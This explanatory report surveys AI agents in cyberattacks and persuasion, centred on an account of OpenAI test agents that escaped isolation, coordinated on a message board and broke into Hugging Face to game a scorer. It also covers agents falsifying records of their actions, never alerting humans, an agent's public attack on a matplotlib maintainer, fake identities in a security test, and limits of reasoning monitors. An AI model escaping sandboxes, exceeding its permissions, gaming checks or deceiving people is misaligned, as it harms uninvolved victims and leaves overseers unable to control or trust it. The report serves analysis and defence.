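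It also doesn't show that the attack succeeded. Trend Micro calls what happened to the 19 organisations "validation activity", which means checking whether a suspected weakness is real. Such a check can come very close to a break-in, but it is not a confirmed theft. The operator's goal is also uncertain, because the operation left no clear record of it.

The confirmed theft comes from the second server, where a person ran the campaign and used a language model to speed up planning and tool-writing. The campaign lasted 24 days in August and September. In one intrusion, the attacker got into a mapping system that still had its original password and took land records, commercial records, passwords and emails. The attacker also targeted computers that run AI models, apparently to get cheap computing power.

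On the third server, an experienced operator had used AI only to help write tools. The operator had run at least six campaigns between January and October.

Three servers are too few to establish which approach works best, but they do show how easily an investigator could overestimate an agent by looking only at its tools. The person using a chatbot is known to have stolen something, and the platform with 44 agents is not, although its design is more striking.

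Trend Micro treats these operations as separate from other attacks on Japan and South Korea that involved ARTEX. Investigators of the ARTEX attacks identified a set of related servers and eight companies that had disclosed breaches, according to eSecurity Planet's *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (2026).

A later investigation suggests that the tools are widely used. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reports about 1,000 such servers since October, most hosting tools like ARTEX. The Japanese response centre JPCERT/CC was tracking 600 to 700 of them. The server count is a better guide to how many people are trying these tools than to how many victims they have, because one server can attack hundreds of organisations or none, and security specialists use the same programs for legitimate tests.

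### Why several attacks have been called "the first"

The five main cases differ most in what is known about the human role:

| Case | Reporter | Goal | Human role | Outcome | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Anthropic | Intelligence | Chose the targets; approved break-ins, use of stolen passwords and data theft | About 30 targets, "a handful" breached | Strong on what Claude did; no named victims or technical traces for others to check |
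| Credential theft, reported September 2026 | Google | Probably money | Broke into one organisation and set up the agents | Thousands of credentials in under six hours | Strong on the theft; weak on how closely a person watched |
| exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | Google | Unclear | Built and launched the system; did not approve exploits | Data stolen from victims, mainly French websites | Strong that the system existed; weaker that it carried out whole thefts alone |
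| Swiss attacks, November 2026 | Swiss NCSC | Unknown | Unknown | Four of five succeeded; no major disruption | Official confirmation with very little detail |
| CyberStrikeAI in Japan, October 2026 | Trend Micro | Unclear | Set up the platform; the rest is unknown | At least 19 organisations probed; no confirmed breach | Strong on automation; weak on harm |

Anthropic, Google and others have each described their cases as the first of their kind. Most of these claims are compatible because each covers a narrow category. Anthropic claimed the first documented attack that ran "largely" without human intervention at scale, and the first in which an agent got into confirmed high-value targets to collect intelligence. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, from May 2026, describes the first attacker Google had found with a zero-day exploit that it believed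 AI had helped to develop. Google may have stopped that attack before it began. The security company Sysdig's claim about a June attack covered only ransomware, and the Swiss claim covered only Switzerland. Google's November claim was that attackers had automated both the discovery and the use of a flaw, with no human involvement.

Headlines tend to drop these limits, which makes the claims false. The Morris worm spread without a human in 1988, so exploit_agent cannot be the first attack of any kind to do so. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, so it is also not the first case of AI agents breaking into a real organisation without a person directing them. These cases do not contradict Google's claim, because it is about people who set out to attack someone.

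A "first" is also only the first case that somebody noticed. Anthropic can see misuse of Claude, but it cannot see an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware. Google found exploit_agent on a server its operator had left unprotected. A more careful operator could have run a similar system months earlier without anyone reporting it. All the companies making these claims sell AI models or security services, so they benefit from the publicity of being first.

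Tracking one observer's assessments over time is more informative than comparing the firsts that different observers reported. In April 2026 Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence work, said that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale had not yet been widely observed (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). In September her team had seen no fully autonomous pipeline in use. On 30 October Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) described "highly-automated intrusions", and by mid-November the team had found exploit_agent. Most of this change is probably real, because the same team had been looking for the same thing all year and the free tools that other investigators found in Japan and Italy spread during the same months, though some of it may come from looking harder.

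## Can an agent attack a target that nobody told it to attack?

Yes. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. They were taking a hacking test that involved other software, and most of them seem to have attacked Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI would score that test. Many noted in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but investigators found none that warned a human.

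### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit vulnerabilities in real software. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers, and on a research model that the company did not plan to release. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without access to the open internet.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined the agents' messages to one another and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

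| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May | During training, agents start leaving each other notes and reach the internet without permission. An OpenAI team notices some of this |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
| 4–7 July | Heavy traffic from agents crashes an internal service. OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the agents' messages, and restarts the tests |
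| 8 July | An agent stuck on its task posts a request for help, and a new message board grows around it |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others join in |
| 12 July | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stop running at the same time for unknown reasons |
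| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in. OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–21 July | An alert about other activity prompts OpenAI to investigate. It links its agents to the break-in and says so publicly |

The agents escaped their isolated environment by exploiting flaws in the systems around it. About 1,200 of them used the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

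The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the agents OpenAI had launched. But Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack, most of them quickly. Contact with other agents therefore seems to have mattered a great deal, although the agents on the board were also the most likely to be stuck.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 servers, gained administrator access to some of the company's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) adds that they reached five customer datasets, internal credentials and a database. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in its released software. Scientific American describes the disclosed damage as limited.

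### The task, the aim and the victim

OpenAI had told each agent to exploit a particular vulnerability in a particular program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves the break-in. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used another method. This is about Level 2 on the scale that Saito and colleagues use for goals, because the operator had fixed both the target and the type of method. The agents replaced the specified target rather than filling a gap in a vague instruction, and a scale based only on the configuration at launch cannot measure that change.

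The agents had a different aim at Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they began looking for ways to fool that check. Some thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier test runs that would show how the scorer worked.

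Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records were the main motive for about 30%. Hugging Face, as quoted by the security company ZeroPath, had concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat the evaluation.

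The percentages are rough. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did the classification, and the investigators had no time to check it carefully. The conclusion is still plausible, because agents that could already calculate a flag had little reason to steal one.

The attack could not have helped the agents, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent got the flag. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the agents' efforts did not improve their scores.

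Hugging Face was harmed even though it had no role in the test. It became a target because agents guessed that it might store something useful, and many of them had no clear idea of how the attack would help. Such attacks are hard for a victim to foresee, because Hugging Face could not have known that agents at another company were looking for clues about a scorer.

### How reward hacking led to an attack

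Training can unintentionally teach an agent reward hacking. If a forbidden shortcut passes the automatic check that determines the reward, training makes the agent more likely to take similar shortcuts later.

OpenAI found examples in the training of the models involved. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test set-up, copied the hidden original and received a reward. Another had to give a post on a simulated social media site a particular time stamp, which the site's interface did not allow. It took administrator control of its machine, changed the time and also received a reward. This kind of probing became more common during one training run that contributed to the research model.

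Agents in ExploitGym had many occasions to fall back on such habits. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Part of the difference may arise because an agent that solves its task can stop before it finds the board. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board.

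Some of the tasks had no legitimate solution. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs are impossible to exploit through the intended vulnerability. That is more than the share of tasks OpenAI's models had never solved, so either the estimate is too high or models had already passed some of these tasks without using the intended vulnerability, which OpenAI's scorer would have accepted.

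Trying to get a higher score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt so that others could learn from the result. One coordinating agent sent hundreds of assignments and had others recruit agents for these experiments that had nearly used up their computing budget. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that reward hacking only partly explains what happened, because many agents were sharing their discoveries. OpenAI attributes this to the research model's training, which had encouraged teamwork that carried over to situations where OpenAI had not allowed it.

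### Doubts, refusals and silence

The agents write out their reasoning as they work, and this text is the best evidence of how they treated the limits of their task. It shows what information they were using, though it isn't a complete record of what caused their actions. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that the agents knew the attack was unauthorized, and found none in which the agent had concluded that it was part of the task. By contrast, in the security exercise that Anthropic disclosed the same month, Claude had mistaken real companies for part of the exercise.

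These doubts rarely stopped an agent. One reasoned that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Another paused because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face. A third agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as authorisation, although the third agent had no authority to give it.

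A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop others from transferring private data. One continued the attack but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. Another proposed emailing the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access, but a second agent vetoed this as manipulation, and the first accepted the veto. The agents' training against harmful behaviour still had some effect, but it was unreliable, since they refused to send a possibly deceptive email while taking part in a break-in.

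Wijk and colleagues also searched all the transcripts for attempts to alert a person. They found between three and six agents that considered it and none that tried. According to an AI system's summary of these cases, the main reasons were that the agents did not regard reporting as their task or saw no easy way to do it. Some raised the problem on the message board instead. The agents did not search for a reporting channel, and the evidence doesn't show whether they would have used a simple one if OpenAI had provided it.

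### A hacking test, an alignment failure or a security failure?

Commentators disagree about what kind of event this was. The evidence best fits an alignment failure, in which the models pursued something their developer didn't intend, and weak security then allowed this to become an attack on another company. The hacking test made the attack more likely and more skilful, but it doesn't fully explain why the agents chose an outside target.

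The computer scientist Cal Newport regards the attack as a by-product of the test. He argues that no agent went "rogue", because ExploitGym systems are meant to get around restrictions and break into servers, and he blames OpenAI's sloppiness. Several facts support him. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, had given some agents enough computing budget to run for days, and had unknowingly set them impossible tasks. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist quoted by Scientific American, says such testing had been normal for years, but that the models had become powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems.

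But similar behaviour had appeared in May, when the agents were not taking a hacking test. In one training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet and could not reach the files it needed, so it tried to break into an internal service to get online. A few days later, an agent looking for a protein database used a stranger's exposed credential to search Hugging Face. These violations were much smaller than the July attack, but as in July, the agents lacked something they needed for a task and went beyond their permissions to get it.

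The agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits, which also counts against Newport's view. A system that breaks into everything because its operator has told it to hack would have no reason to note this.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calls the incident a textbook alignment failure and stresses that the model was not malicious. That seems right, since the agents showed little interest in harming Hugging Face for its own sake. But the Alliance goes too far in adding that the model did exactly what its developers had asked. OpenAI's instructions had limited the agents to the intended vulnerability, and the agents violated them by doing what their training had often rewarded.

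The case for a security failure rests mainly on the warnings that OpenAI missed. In late May, a team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, the staff who followed up the alert found the improvised message board and linked it to ExploitGym, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the crash in July, the leaders handling the response did not realise how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

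Better isolation would probably have protected Hugging Face, whatever the agents were trying to do. But it would not have changed their behaviour, and the same models might have looked for a way around the next barrier. Treating the incident as a security failure explains why the attack succeeded, but not why hundreds of agents attempted it.

### Would it happen in ordinary use?

OpenAI says that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the incident. It has three kinds of evidence:

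- Its filters for dangerous hacking requests would have flagged what the models wrote during high-risk ExploitGym tasks.
- In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and software that it uses in its products.
- A second model that reviews risky actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript that OpenAI tested.

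Given these results, a repeat on the scale of July is much less likely in an ordinary product. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the safeguards, but they also think the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions. The conditions were also unusual, because few customers give an agent an impossible hacking task and some of the agents could reason for far longer than OpenAI's products allow.

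A hundredfold reduction still leaves some risk. If it applied directly to the number of attackers, 7 agents would have attacked instead of 700. The harm could have fallen even further, because seven agents might never have found each other. But a single agent found the exposed credentials, and a single agent was the first to run code on Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This claim is weaker than it sounds because OpenAI had improved the monitors after studying the incident, so it tested them on behaviour they had been adjusted to recognise. OpenAI was already using such monitors elsewhere but had not applied them to these tests.

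Küsters doubts that such monitoring offers much practical protection, since spotting a problem in one transcript is easier than raising useful alarms across millions. If a monitor checked a million runs and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would have 1,000 false alarms to investigate, which would take 500 hours at half an hour each. And an alarm helps only if someone acts on it, as the alert of 27 June showed.

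Agents may also interfere with the evidence that a monitor reads. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their collection, in which an agent had falsified the record of some of its actions. All the cases they found were small experiments aimed at deceiving the automatic scorer rather than people. OpenAI says no such attempt it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors use. Both findings can be true if OpenAI's monitors rely on a different record from the one the investigators saw, but it is not clear from either account whether they do.

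Other evidence suggests that the underlying behaviour is common. Fortune (2026) reports that METR could not confidently measure the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol because the model tried to cheat so often. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's agents had also escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies in which agents acted against their developers' or users' intentions. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of these cases were probably far less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, and many took place in tests, where developers look hardest for such behaviour.

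OpenAI's safeguards also protect only people who use its products. OpenAI expects other models, including open-weight ones, to reach similar abilities soon. Someone who runs such a model without filters or monitoring and gives it a task it cannot complete would recreate much of the situation that led to the July attack, even if they meant no harm.

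## Do such agents also target people?

Such agents also target people. They can steal a person's money, change their opinion or damage their reputation. In experiments, AI systems have got people to click on deceptive links and have out-argued champion debaters. Outside experiments, two agents tried in 2026 to discredit people who had obstructed their tasks. Coordinated groups of agents could also shift public opinion, but this is still a forecast.

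### Fraud

Phishing means sending a deceptive message to get someone to reveal a password, send money or open a malicious link. Spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient, which used to take the attacker time for every victim. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) built a tool that automates this work. It searches the web for information about the target, writes a profile and an email, sends the email and records whether the recipient clicks the link.

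They tried it on 101 volunteers, whom they recruited mainly through universities. The volunteers had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails and learned the real purpose only afterwards. Each belonged to one of four groups:

| Type of email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI, fully automated | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human intervention | 56% |

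With about 25 people in each group, a result of 54% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The experiment shows that the AI emails worked better than spam, but not that AI was as good as the experts. The experts wrote a single email for their whole group, while the tool wrote a different one for each person. The volunteers had also told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, which made it easy for the tool to find the right person. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates, so it isn't a second experiment.

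*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger test, with 7,700 participants, in which the search for personal information started from their email addresses. Generic emails had a click rate of 3.9%, whether a person or a model wrote them. The rate rose to 10.0% for emails personalised by a model and 24.2% for those personalised by people. BIFOLD (2026), the Berlin institute where two of the researchers work, expects higher rates with stronger models and in less controlled conditions.

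Automation can make up for a lower success rate through volume. At these rates, a thousand automated emails would produce 100 clicks, and a person would have to tailor more than 400 emails to get as many. An intruder may need only one click, though not every click leads to a theft. If 20 employees of a company each receive an email and decide independently whether to click, the chance that at least one does is 55% with generic emails and 88% with automatically personalised ones.

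In romance-baiting scams, criminals spend weeks building an online relationship with a victim before steering them to a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports that people in scam compounds, many of them trafficked or coerced, now do this work, each handling dozens of conversations at once. In its experiment, participants exchanged messages for seven days without knowing that one of their partners was an AI agent. They trusted the agent more than the human operator, and 46% did what the agent asked, compared with 18% for the human. These results suggest that criminals could replace some of this labour with software. They don't show how many victims would pay, because complying with a request in a study is much easier than handing over one's savings.

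### Persuasion in an open conversation

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who persuade others for a living or for sport. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. AI moved opinions by about 13 points more than the control conversation did, and no group of humans matched it:

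| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

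AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

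A persuader gains little from telling the truth. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models could raise people's belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. Telling the models to use only accurate information greatly weakened their false arguments, but an attacker has no reason to give that instruction. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracies.

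Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether people would donate money. Participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control conversation, canvassers increased the average donation by 7 pence and AI by 21 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline matters a lot to someone who wants to win next year's election, but much less to a fraudster, because victims usually can't get their money back once they've sent it.

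### Why a hidden goal is harder to pursue

Everyone in those experiments had agreed to discuss the issue. An agent concealing its goal can't rely on the issue coming up, and raising it may reveal that goal. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured how much difference this makes.

Researchers built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered US voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could bring up the subject naturally. Others kept the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. A third group used only the ordinary chatbot.

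The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was small but detectable, and the open one was about ten times as large.

One reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered it.

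But rarity explains only part of the covert arguments' weaker effect. Velez and colleagues estimated that the effect on people who actually received them was twice the average, but still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert remarks were also shorter, typically 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. Their smaller effect fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that persuasion depends on the amount of information.

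The comparison also favours the open conversation because the researchers measured opinions immediately after it, whereas a covert remark might have been weeks old when they measured its effect. Among participants whose chats had offered an opening for the covert message in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving it rose to about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. That group was not a random sample, so the figure is rough, but timing probably explains part of the gap.

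Users were also more likely to rate the covert chatbot as biased and less willing to recommend it, although it was instructed to avoid suspicion. Arguing at greater length makes an agent with a hidden goal more persuasive but also easier to detect.

This trade-off limits some agents more than others. An ordinary assistant has to wait for its user to raise the right subject, but an agent that approaches strangers, as in a scam, can choose the subject and argue openly while hiding only what it is and whom it works for. A scam agent can thus combine persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, with manipulation, which deceives them, a distinction Simon (2026) draws in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*.

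An assistant may also be asked for advice on a matter it wants to influence. For example, an official might ask an agent to compare two suppliers when the agent has a hidden reason to prefer one. The agent doesn't have to find a chance to raise the subject, and the official expects a long, detailed answer. Neither experiment tested this situation, so the 1-point result offers little reassurance about it. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI systems that try to influence the people who audit them.

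### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Anyone can propose a change to such open-source software, and the maintainers decide whether to accept it. The agent had proposed a small speed improvement. Willison, who described the exchange on 12 February, considered the proposal clearly AI-generated.

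Shambaugh rejected it. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and as Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he had set this task aside for beginners to learn from. The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words and linked to it in the discussion. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the agent accused him in the post of "gatekeeping" and of rejecting the code only because an AI had written it.

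Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where people had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never said. It withdrew the article and admitted that an AI tool had invented the quotations.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously later that month. According to the statement on The Shamblog, Shambaugh's site, the agent ran on OpenClaw, and its job was to find and fix errors in scientific software and blog about its work. The operator gave it little supervision and usually told it to answer comments itself. A file describing its personality included instructions to think of itself as a brilliant programmer, hold strong opinions, defend free speech and not back down when it was right. The file also included instructions not to be obnoxious or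 reveal private information, and it contained no instruction to attack anyone.

The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. Either the operator or the agent may have written them.

The Decoder reports that the operator apologised and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. The denial is hard to check, and one clause of the statement reads as an admission of telling the agent what to say, probably because the word "not" is missing. The agent's public record somewhat supports the operator's account. The Shamblog shows that the agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but the operator could have messaged the agent at any time.

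Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. Those odds seem reasonable, though only the operator's private messages to the agent could settle the question. If the agent did act without direction, it attacked a person even though its instructions concerned only software and blogging.

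### False identities in a security test

The incident AISI discovered in July 2026 is better documented, because its staff could examine the full record of each run. In a hacking test with internet access, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code.

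A member of the public, Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer about the code. SC Media reports that the agent then used a separate fake account to try to discredit Demir. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive people or told it not to. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of those actions involved Mythos 5. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its targets were real. Whether it understood makes no difference to the people it targeted, but it affects what can be inferred about the model from the case, because an agent that thinks it is playing a game may behave differently when it knows it isn't.

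### Could swarms of agents change public opinion?

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that groups of cooperating agents could manipulate the beliefs of whole populations by imitating the way people behave in groups. Older networks of automated accounts, by contrast, mostly repeat what their operators give them. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on the risks in Africa, builds on their argument and defines a swarm as a group of agents that keep partly stable identities or roles, act on shared information, adapt to the responses they get and pursue a common aim with some independence. Agents in the most advanced swarms also revise their intermediate goals and redistribute the work among themselves.

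Much of the technical part of this argument is well supported. The agents that attacked Hugging Face divided up work without being told to, and the agent in AISI's test created a small group of fake supporters. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that a single AI can persuade people one at a time. But the paper on Africa acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used.

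The evidence for an effect on public opinion is much weaker. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now get highly persuasive AI, yet there is no evidence of it working in the real world. This objection is serious but not decisive, because a covert campaign would try to leave no trace. An effect of one or two percentage points could also change the result of a close race, yet be hard to separate from everything else that happens before an election.

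The experiment by Velez and colleagues doesn't settle the matter either, because a swarm could join discussions already about its subject instead of waiting for a chance to raise it. A swarm could also make an unusual opinion look common, which a single chatbot can't do. But social media posts are short, and AI was most persuasive in long conversations full of information. A swarm that relied on private conversations would need a great many strangers to keep talking about politics.

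Schroeder and colleagues themselves write that the impact of swarms is "not predetermined". A better test would place coordinated agents among consenting users of an experimental social network and measure whether apparent agreement changes people's minds.

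## How can defenders and AI developers respond?

Defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, and AI developers can restrict who uses their most capable models. Both measures help, but neither has kept up with the agents. AI now finds flaws much faster than people repair them, which favours attackers wherever repairs are slow. Restricted access gave selected defenders a lead of about seven months before a similarly capable model became available for anyone to download.

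### Do these agents favour attackers or defenders?

Attackers are exploiting more zero-days than they used to. Google's November 2026 report counted 22 in August alone, according to Otto. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, give Google's totals for earlier years, which had been fairly stable:

| Period | Exploited zero-days | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
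| 2023 | 100 | 8.3 |
| 2024 | 78 | 6.5 |
| 2025 | 90 | 7.5 (Google rounds this to eight) |
| 2026, before August | – | 11 |
| August 2026 | 22 | 22 |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 22 zero-days exploited in August. If attackers used zero-days independently at a steady rate of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once every 440 months. In practice, one attacker may combine several flaws, so high months are more common than that. The count also includes only attacks that somebody discovered, and investigators with better tools will discover more. It also doesn't show how many of the 22 flaws AI had found.

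Attackers are also making more use of flaws that are already public. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that monthly disclosures of vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose by about two-thirds. In September Google attributed the rise to the rapid use of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

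The November figures don't fit that explanation well. If attackers used 11 zero-days a month until July and 22 in August, zero-days also rose by about two-thirds. But the two counts may follow different rules, and neither measures how quickly attackers act.

In early 2026, an AI agent built by Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in software from the security firm BeyondTrust. Within four days of the public announcement, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw, and five more followed within the week. The agent had done useful defensive work, but the announcement also helped attackers who could move faster than BeyondTrust's customers.

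Half of the flaws that AI discovers let an attacker run programs on the victim's machine remotely, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026).

Some of the new exploits are of little use to attackers. In October, hundreds of exploits followed the repair of two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Most of them did not work, and Otto reports that AI had probably written most of them. Sorting through them wastes time for both attackers and defenders, but an attacker needs only one that works.

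Unsupervised agents leave traces, which are a more useful advantage for defenders if somebody is watching for them. Otherwise, the traces only help investigators work out afterwards what happened.

### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them

Software makers have an advantage over attackers because they can check their code before they release it, and a single repair protects every customer who installs it. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in 2025, automated systems searched 54 million lines of code and found 86% and repaired 68% of the flaws that the organisers had planted. The average task took 45 minutes and cost $152. Google already uses one agent, Big Sleep, to find flaws and another, CodeMender, to repair them, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group.

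Project Glasswing is the best-known attempt to use this advantage on a large scale. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws. It gave the model to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before other models with the same skill became widely available.

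By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives a total of at least 129,000 verified flaws by October. But Anthropic had already acknowledged in June that the bottleneck had become checking, reporting and repairing the flaws the model found.

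In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public record of findings. On 9 November the record contained 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

The project has probably led to more than the 217 recorded fixes. Partners also scan private software, whose flaws need not appear in a public record, which may explain why the record is so much shorter than the total of 129,000. A maintainer may also fix a flaw without anyone updating the entry. But even if there were ten times as many fixes, more than nine in ten of the listed findings would remain unfixed.

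Much of the extra work falls on the maintainers of free software, often volunteers, who have to read every report, including the wrong ones. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of the 34 published reports about it did not describe vulnerabilities. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are genuine. Part of the gap could come from real faults that the maintainers don't consider security problems. One project is also too small a sample to judge the rest by.

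VulnCheck calls the findings underwhelming, partly because attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits Anthropic with finding. This is weak evidence against the project, because few flaws are ever exploited, whoever finds them, and successful repairs would also keep the number low.

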